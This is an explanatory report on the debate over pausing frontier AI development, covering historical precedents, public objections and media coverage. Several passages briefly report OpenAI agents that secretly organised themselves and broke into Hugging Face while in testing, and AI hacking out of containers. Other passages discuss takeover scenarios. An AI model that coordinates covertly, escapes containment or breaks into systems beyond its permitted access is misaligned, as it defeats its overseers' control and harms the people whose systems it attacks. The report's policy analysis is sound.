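When critics call a pause unrealistic, advocates point to technologies that people have restrained. They usually cite the same four examples, all of which are real cases of restraint.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting is the closest precedent for the six-month pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers complied. About seven months later, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the work proved safer than people had feared.

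But the biologists were mostly academics who depended on public grants, so the funding agencies could enforce the rules, and hardly anyone stood to lose a fortune. They could also work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally trusted way to contain a very capable model. Asilomar is also an awkward example for Sanders or Landemore, because a small group of experts made the decision.

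The limits on human cloning have lasted much longer. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and many countries soon banned cloning babies. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Yet almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, although Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Governments left most other genetic research alone, just as a ban on superintelligence could leave narrower AI alone.

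There is less temptation to clone a human than to break a pause on AI. Few people want a cloned baby, and a country that produced one would gain no military or commercial advantage. The world can also survive a breach of the cloning taboo. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo, announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison and the taboo held. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, humanity would not survive the first breach of a ban on building it.

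Nuclear weapons provide a discouraging precedent for an informal pause between rivals, but a more encouraging one for treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. The 1963 test ban treaty ended American, British and Soviet explosions in the air, under water and in space, though all three countries continued testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do.

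PauseAI has the success of nuclear inspections in mind when it models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large clusters of AI chips, like enrichment plants, are expensive and hard to hide. But a thief can copy a finished model in hours, which is impossible with a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, while a worldwide halt would require the leaders in AI to stop too. AI companies can also hope to sell to a mass market, which never existed for nuclear weapons.

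The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, has the best results. Countries first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They tightened the limits as the evidence and the alternatives improved. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and every member of the United Nations joined. When somebody in eastern China began making one of the gases again, scientists detected it in the air.

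The treaty's history suggests that a modest first limit can grow into a ban, which should encourage people who favour pacing. Still, scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer before governments signed, whereas the worst dangers of AI remain forecasts. CFC manufacturers also had substitutes to sell. Ralston's substitute for superintelligence is specialised AI, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars. That might satisfy a drug company, but not a company that plans to sell one system that can do every job.

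## What are the main public objections, and how do advocates answer them?

Some critics object to one country or company pausing alone, while others object to any pause, even a worldwide one. The warning about China is an objection to pausing alone, since it would mostly disappear if China paused too. An agreement with China would not address the other objections, and it would strengthen two of them, because a worldwide pause needs more inspectors than a national one and leaves no country free to develop new medicines in the meantime.

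### China would go ahead

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for The Washington Post, argues that if the United States fell behind in AI, it could not catch up. During the Cold War, if the Soviet Union got ahead in missiles, the United States could build more. But Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who points out that better AI helps to build better AI. The country in front would therefore improve faster and might stay ahead for good. Thiessen thinks the real threat to humanity is that Americans will panic and slow or stop AI development.

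Republican leaders agree. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), on the opinion site UnHerd, Leavy objected even to Dario Amodei's milder proposal.

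These are objections to America stopping alone. The subheading of Thiessen's article opposes a "nuclear-style freeze", but the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop. A critic who rejects that kind of freeze has to show that China would refuse it or cheat.

Brose's claim that a lead can become permanent is partly testable. Amodei believes AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If leads grow as Brose describes, America's should now be widening. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the research lead at only a few months, and the Chinese experts in Qi's article think China is closing the gap. It still looks possible for China to catch up from that distance. If the gap widens sharply over the next year, Thiessen will have a much stronger case.

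The same claim worries people who want to slow down, because the country that wins such a race may not be able to control the AI it has built. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to fall behind permanently might do something desperate before that happened.

Advocates of a pause usually answer that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Sanders (2026) wrote in *Pause AI Development NOW*, the post announcing his bill, that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or Chinese one. His bill would direct the US government to work to prevent such a superintelligence everywhere. Hyams (2026) made a similar appeal in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, shortly before Xi Jinping's September visit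 to Washington. Chris Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails.

Chinese commentators say much the same. Experts quoted in Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, also in Global Times, warned that no winner could escape the risks. But Beijing can print this in a state newspaper without committing to anything, and the experts in Qi's article see both American camps, for and against slowing down, as trying to contain China. One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought after a debate between two AI researchers that America should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate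 what we should do next*). An actual offer that includes inspections might show whether China would sign a treaty and keep to it, which speeches won't.

Parrack has a reply that doesn't need a treaty. He thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's and would take China years to match. American companies could therefore limit the computing power they use for research and keep selling AI as before. Suppose they have nine chips for every Chinese one and use three for research. If they halved that to one and a half, they would still use more chips for research than China has in total.

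This is a good answer to Leavy, who was attacking a slowdown, but a weaker one to Thiessen, because in a full pause the American research chips would do no frontier research, while China's would continue to.

### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks and Max Hodak argued about pausing AI development on stage at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, and he had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before the panel. Hodak co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs a competitor, Science Corporation.

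Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The pause would exempt narrow models, such as AlphaFold and voice models, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but said the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

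Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He takes the technology seriously and thinks today's models already count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. His objection applies to any pause that governments enforce, and most of all to a worldwide one, which would require inspections in every country. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, made a related objection in a 2023 post quoted by Fortune. He wrote that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt technologies they don't understand would set "a terrible precedent".

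Whether Hodak is right depends on how much computing power a dangerous training run needs. The biggest runs take place in a few buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspecting them is intrusive for their owners but doesn't require reading private messages or searching homes. Sanders's bill would add prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). That should deter the heads of large companies, who are easy to find.

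Enforcement would get harder over time because better methods let developers get the same result with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and the number needed falls to a third each year. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough, and after eight years, about 15. The draft treaty described earlier already starts monitoring at roughly that level, with sixteen chips running for a week. Universities and small firms own that many, so a pause that began with a few dozen inspectors could end up closer to what Hodak fears.

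Governments could slow this down by also restricting research into better methods. But researchers can work out a new method on a whiteboard, which inspectors can't monitor. A pause of two or three years on the largest runs therefore needs little surveillance, while one that lasts for decades might need a great deal. Advocates of the longer pause need to answer Hodak's objection more fully.

### "Pause to do what?"

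In his post of 3 September, Sanders quoted Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that had secretly organised themselves and broken into Hugging Face. Patel objected on X that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover" and said that anyone who wants a pause should be able to say what it is for.

Patel would support a pause to check the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of self-improvement. Those systems would need to be well monitored, reliably aligned, and good enough at alignment to align their successors. But he thought a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it, Tech Times UK reported.

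His point is mostly about timing. If the world can manage only one pause, and only for a year or so, using it before the systems that matter exist would waste it. Patel gave another reason for waiting in the subtitle of his November debate: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A halt without public understanding might collapse as soon as it became expensive.

Several people have since proposed quite different uses for the time. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled nearly three weeks after the exchange would set up a federal agency with rules and a review process during the pause, but this doesn't answer Patel's worry about alignment. Hendrycks wants companies to make existing models more reliable and secure, close jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and help patch critical infrastructure. Lifland would use a pause partly to persuade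 China that America was serious.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, came closest to meeting Patel's demand when he appeared on Patel's podcast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier AI methods until security and alignment are ready, and to concentrate on those two things meanwhile. This gives the pause a purpose and a condition for ending it, though somebody would still have to judge when alignment was ready.

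Christiano also disagrees about how much time is left. Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. On those odds, a plan to wait for a better moment to pause could easily miss that moment. Sanders's post quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the OpenAI incident, saying she was not sure there would be "another warning shot before it's too late".

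The dispute depends largely on whether safety research on today's models will still be useful for much more capable ones. If it will, researchers would learn something useful from an early pause, and Patel is wrong to wait. But he is right that researchers would spend an early pause studying the wrong models if the important problems appear only in the last generation before an intelligence explosion. Researchers can test this by checking how often methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next.

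### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited a 2021 paper, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, were unhappy that the letter cited it and published a reply on 31 March 2023.

Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these recommendations (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the harms of AI are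 already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. It therefore calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

This objection combines two complaints. The first is that attention is limited, so a newspaper or parliament that worries about extinction will worry less about a biased hiring program. The second is that blaming the machine excuses the company. Later that year, an editorial in the journal Nature made the first complaint, telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

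Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductions, while the fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

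Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, participants who had read about extinction should have rated those harms lower than participants who had read nothing. The table gives the differences in ratings.

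| Rating of present harms | Study 1: 3,000 people in the US | Study 2: 3,000 people in the US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can cause (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not tested | +0.12 |
| What AI can cause (1 to 10) | not tested | not tested | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not tested | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not tested | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven numbers is negative. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected their results because, with so many tests, a few will look significant by luck. After the correction, only the +0.18 in Study 1 was clearly significant. The −0.42 just missed the usual threshold and did not reappear in the larger Study 3.

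The extinction headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants still considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Emma Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one frightening story makes readers worry less about other problems, but they are less informative about what Gebru and her colleagues feared. Participants answered right after reading a few headlines in 2024, while most people in 2026 have seen such headlines for months. Editors and senators also have limited front-page space and hearing time, so they have to choose between topics in a way that survey participants don't. To settle that part, someone would have to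 measure whether legislatures' and newsrooms' work on bias, labour and copyright fell as their work on extinction rose.

Some supporters of the extinction warnings answer that the subject deserves attention even if it draws some away from other issues. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the bigger the possible catastrophe, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

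The complaint has changed since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, accepts in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that AI can hack its way out of a container, because it already has. He objects to the scenarios newspapers add, such as a rogue AI that designs a supervirus, because he thinks they mostly express fear and don't point to any realistic change in policy. That is a fair criticism of some op-eds, but a treaty on training runs and an agency with a review process are both policies, whatever their merits.

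### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for helpful rules?

An op-ed in the science magazine Undark argued that AI companies warn about hypothetical disasters because they give up very little by doing so, and would have to give up much more to fix the harm they already cause. Bender had made a similar criticism of the 2023 letter, which she thought fed the hype around AI while being presented as a warning about the technology.

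Some critics also suspect that large companies want regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

Advocates usually reply that many of the people who want a pause have nothing to sell. PauseAI's volunteers don't own an AI company, and Sanders wants to tax AI companies. In November, Hendrycks accused Anthropic on stage of having no safety plan, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote the company. This reply answers the charge against the movement but not the one against the companies.

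AI companies' lobbying is better evidence than their essays of whether their warnings are a bid for regulation. If they were, the companies should have welcomed regulation when legislators offered it. Hendrycks says they blocked it for years, and OpenAI's president has helped to fund a super PAC that fights state AI laws. The accusation of regulatory capture therefore fits OpenAI badly. It fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic has donated to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would also do that, so the donation doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives.

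A pause would help large companies less than some other rules would. A trillion-dollar company could easily afford $50 million in compulsory safety tests, but that expense could ruin a start-up. A ceiling on the size of training runs restrains the largest developers first, and a smaller firm could use the pause to catch up. The leaders would keep their customers, though, and no newcomer could overtake them by building something better. Critics worried about monopoly have good reason to ask who wrote the rules and how much it costs to follow them, but these questions are about the design of a pause and don't show that the danger from AI is invented.

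### What would a delay cost?

One objection to a pause is that people would die of ordinary diseases while waiting for cures that AI could have brought sooner, and nobody would blame the pause for their deaths. This is why Amodei supports slowing down but won't go further. At the start of his essay in favour of slowing down, he says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

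Ng made the same objection in 2023, pointing to education, healthcare and food as areas where AI was already helping people. The objection applies to any pause but, unlike the warning about China, it gets stronger as more countries join. If only America stopped, a Chinese laboratory could still find a cure that would eventually reach American patients, who would have to wait longer for it if every country stopped.

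Many advocates reply by proposing exemptions. Hendrycks would let narrow medical models continue. According to Constantin, he also said that the top AI companies other than Google earn their money from coding and have hardly anyone working on health, sometimes one employee or none. If that's true, stopping their largest training runs would harm patients less than the companies suggest. But a general model can help a biologist whether or not its maker employs a healthcare team, so the exemption protects patients only if specialised models can do most of the useful work.

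Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers a different reply with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, people who want the benefits of AI as soon as possible should support some restraint now, because going too fast can take longer overall. For example, a serious accident could frighten governments into shutting down far more than a cautious schedule would have delayed. This argument supports pacing or a short pause, but not a fifty-year halt, which would delay the benefits longer than almost any accident would.

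How much a delay in AI would harm patients also depends on what limits medical progress. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, slower discovery does patients little harm until that backlog runs out. If there is no backlog, a drug discovered a year later also reaches the market a year later. One could check by counting the promising drugs waiting for trials.

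### Is it better to adapt than to stop?

Trials are also the favourite example of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who think the argument about speed misses something. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they ask whether a person believes that AI can transform society and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society.

Many heads of AI companies believe AI will be transformative and ignore the obstacles, expecting a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and his two colleagues were surprised to find that some of the industry's strongest critics also think everything depends on how models improve, and see slowing that improvement as the main way to stay safe. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to keep existing professions and institutions as they are. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both the technology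 and the obstacles seriously, and in November they started a non-profit to work on this.

They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They would look for ways to speed up drug testing. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

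They say that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor took a harder line a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to take decades to transform society, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet.

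*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, replies to that essay. She suspects the essay is popular because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She may be right, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better reply. Slow organisations limit what AI does when somebody has to buy it, install it and trust it. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked another company, so slow adoption and retraining didn't hold them back.

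Still, the same incident shows why resilience matters. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the DealBook audience that his company had fought back with its own AI. Hendrycks also included patching critical infrastructure in his list of what AI companies could do during a pause. He and Kapoor's group could agree on much of the work, but they would disagree about whether companies should keep training larger models while others did it.

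Kapoor and his colleagues are running a test that bears on this. They ask AI agents to do open-ended research, where answers can't be checked automatically, and send the papers to expert reviewers. So far the reviewers have firmly rejected them. If that continues, AI will probably not be able to run its own development soon, and institutions will have time to adapt without a pause. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Once reviewers begin to accept the papers, progress inside AI companies could speed up a great deal even if hospitals, courts and schools have not changed.

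## How have the press, film and online video covered the idea?

Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of news stories about AI by subject and tone, but nobody seems to have published a study of how the media cover a pause. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) came closest, combining a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identified three main debates, one of which included whether to slow AI down or speed it up. So the question was common, but this is little evidence of how well reporters handled it.

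### How much of the news is about extinction?

Newspapers covered worries about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, concern about loss of control had grown, and so had hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

Coverage then increased greatly. The European Commission's research centre, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) between January 2022 and July 2025. It lists a peak in January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and further surges in May 2023 and early 2024, but none in March 2023, when the pause letter came out.

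The tone also darkened. Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and three colleagues found that 46% of articles about generative AI were negative, and that positive coverage was declining, according to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024). They described four narratives:

- AI could escape human control and perhaps cause extinction.
- Developers should go faster, because the benefits outweigh small risks.
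- Present harms, such as deepfakes and environmental damage, matter more than speculative ones.
- Governments should deal with present and existential risks together.

Support for a pause isn't tied to any one of these narratives. Only the second clearly rules a pause out, and someone could want one because of extinction risk or because of deepfakes.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT's release, journalists used more language of warning and made more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. A reader who learns only that AI is dangerous can't tell whether a six-month halt to training would help.

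Whether 46% is a lot depends on how gloomy the rest of the news is. Piper and Pearman (2026) checked this in *The Many Morals of AI*, using 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 4,000 of the articles were not mainly about AI. Two language models labelled each article's tone and wrote down its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it.

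North American journalists were negative about AI mostly because they were negative about other subjects too. In North America, an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for an article about something else. In the other regions, the chance was 13% to 15% for AI articles and 15% to 25% for the rest. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the more negative tone of the North American articles.

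This makes it harder to believe that the press was in a panic. Grady and Castro (2023) made that charge in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, two months after the pause letter. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained that the public was getting the science-fiction version of AI, with far more dystopias than utopias.

Counts of story topics don't support the strong form of this complaint. Existential threats appeared in 9.0% of the AI-risk coverage in Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Societal risks were far more common. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, likewise found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about the technology's social and economic effects. According to *Disappointment or hype?*, three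 major American dailies mostly took a cautious tone and wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures.

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) gives a much higher figure. It found "vulnerability, fear, and existential risk" in 19 of 55 articles (35%) touching on education and ChatGPT in The Globe and Mail and The Economist. But that category would include a professor's fear that students will cheat, and the articles ran only to 20 May 2023, so they cover only a short period after the pause letter. The category was also much more common in The Globe and Mail (17 of 44 articles) than in The Economist (2 of 11).

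Press coverage may also be biased in the other direction. Researchers from Manchester and Groningen read AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They repeatedly found a discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability", according to the summary in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. A journalist who writes this way can be very critical of AI and still never ask whether anyone could stop it.

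Most of these corpora end in 2024 or earlier. A count from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's thread spread around the world, would almost certainly include more stories about extinction. Those stories might not distract readers from other worries, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make readers take present harms less seriously.

### Do left and right cover it differently?

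*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. The study used a language model to list the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks. Its American sample contained 7,893 articles from January 2022 to October 2024.

| Share of articles that mention this kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
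|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The same category could cover very different concerns. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were unfair to conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour.

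The difference most relevant to a pause is in how outlets covered safety failures. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that didn't work well enough, such as a chatbot whose "crude guardrails" were easy to break. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems so capable that they might annihilate humankind, which is surprising because Republican leaders later opposed a moratorium. But Allaham and colleagues gave only examples of this difference and did not count how often it appeared, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets. They also had to leave out paywalled articles.

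Two news outlets described the London march of 21 November 2026 differently in their headlines. CiudadCCS, a newspaper founded by the socialist city government of Caracas, wrote that young people were marching to demand a pause on AI. Anadolu Ajansı, the state news agency of Turkey's conservative government, wrote that hundreds of activists wanted stricter regulation, and did not mention a pause. The CiudadCCS headline was closer to the main demand of the march's organiser, PauseAI's British chapter. The difference may have had nothing to do with politics, since an editor short of space could have chosen either wording.

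### Why podcast guests disagree

Long podcasts give people time to explain how they reached an opinion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used this to find out where opposing arguments about AI part ways. They took the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews that typically last two to three hours, and worked in four steps:

1. Two AI models separately summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third model compares the summaries and combines them.
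2. The models break each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also fill in premises that the guest needed but never stated.
3. They pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from another guest, and ask whether one person could hold both.
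4. If not, they look for the premises that clash. A clash is a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other clash.

The optimist in their main example on extinction is Yann LeCun, who opposed the 2023 pause letter. LeCun argues that AI will become smarter gradually, so engineers can begin with systems as clever as a cat and add guardrails as they go. He also expects many developers to have AI at once, and says people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. Because new technologies have always led to countermeasures, he concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

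The pessimist is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who starts from the premise that AI will keep improving and eventually modify itself. Guaranteeing its safety permanently would require writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has ever done this, a premise that Yampolskiy left unstated and the models added. Mathematical checks can approach certainty but never reach it, and nobody could correct an error that killed everyone. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

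The researchers traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI could undo a catastrophe, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to mistakes that nobody survives. Both men agree that extinction would be terrible.

Neither chain mentions a pause, and neither gives much reason for a temporary one. If LeCun is right that engineers learn to make AI safe by building it, a halt would interrupt that learning. If Yampolskiy is right, only a permanent halt would help. The case for a pause of a few years needs a third view, that people can solve the problem but need more time. A programme that invited only these two would leave that view out.

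The wider results resemble this example. Guests' conclusions about extinction clashed in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root clashes and forecasts another 26%, far more than their shares of the premises. Claims about current facts made up only 19% of the root clashes, though they were 39% of the premises. Value judgements were also less common among the clashes than among the premises. If this pattern holds, evidence about how AI behaves could move the debate more than appeals to values.

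Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. They worked from the summaries, though, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. In addition, one podcaster chose all the guests.

### How the format changes the message

An opinion page lets one writer make a whole case without interruption. In TIME in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and explained how governments would enforce it. The Atlantic ran Matteo Wong's *AI Doomerism is a Decoy* that June. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites both articles, but someone who read only one of the magazines would have seen only one of them. Grady and Castro wanted policymakers to pause new laws aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" had died down.

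Broadcast interviews have to fit long arguments into a few sentences. In *The AI Doc* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview from 8 October, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, described AI development as an arms race. He argued that the race changes once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. This is a short, memorable version of the stag hunt, but it leaves out how the rivals would check on each other. The other guest, the film director Daniel Roher, was also frightened, so viewers heard two people who broadly agreed.

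Short videos have even less room. Yampolskiy's eight premises and conclusion come to about 150 words in the researchers' condensed version, or roughly a minute of speech, so a one-minute video could fit the argument only by leaving out every example and objection. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about AI in health from December 2022 to December 2024. TikTok and Reddit users paid less attention to risks than professional writers did, though TikTok users might well treat extinction differently from AI in health.

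*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary Roher directed with Charlie Tyrell, presents several sides of the debate. It opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and in American cinemas on 27 March. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how he first talks to the "doomers" and despairs, then, at his wife's urging, looks for hope among the "boosters". The cast list on Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026) includes Yudkowsky and Harris as well as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

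The film ends with ten to fifteen minutes urging viewers to campaign for AI regulation, according to Reeling Reviews' *The AI Doc*. That is a much broader demand than a pause. The campaign page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide and seven principles. The first is that companies should build AI safely and transparently, which a person can support without wanting anyone to stop building it.

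Critics disagreed about the film's balance. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on RogerEbert.com, praised it for trying to start a conversation more than to draw conclusions. Screen Daily wrote that the film's attempt to be fair had left it without any real perspective. Emily Bender, who had given Roher an interview, and Decca Muldowney called the film a vehicle for "hype of the doomer-booster variety". Doomers and boosters both assume that AI is enormously powerful, so in their view, hearing from both sides doesn't correct the mistake.

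| Example | What the speaker or film asked for | For how long | Did an opponent speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | Worldwide halt to large training runs | Indefinitely | No |
| Harris on Democracy Now!, 2026 | Guardrails in place of a race | No set period | No |
| Dan Hendrycks at the DealBook Summit, 2026 | Halt to the biggest training runs | Indefinitely | Yes, Max Hodak |
| Paul Christiano on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, 2026 | Pause in frontier AI methods | Until security and alignment are ready | Yes, the host had opposed pausing at once |
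| *The AI Doc*, 2026 | Regulation and global cooperation | No set period | Yes, heads of AI companies and other enthusiasts |

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It took $1.3 million, which would be 130,000 tickets at $10 each. It reached Netflix and other services by 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, a figure for potential rather than actual viewers.

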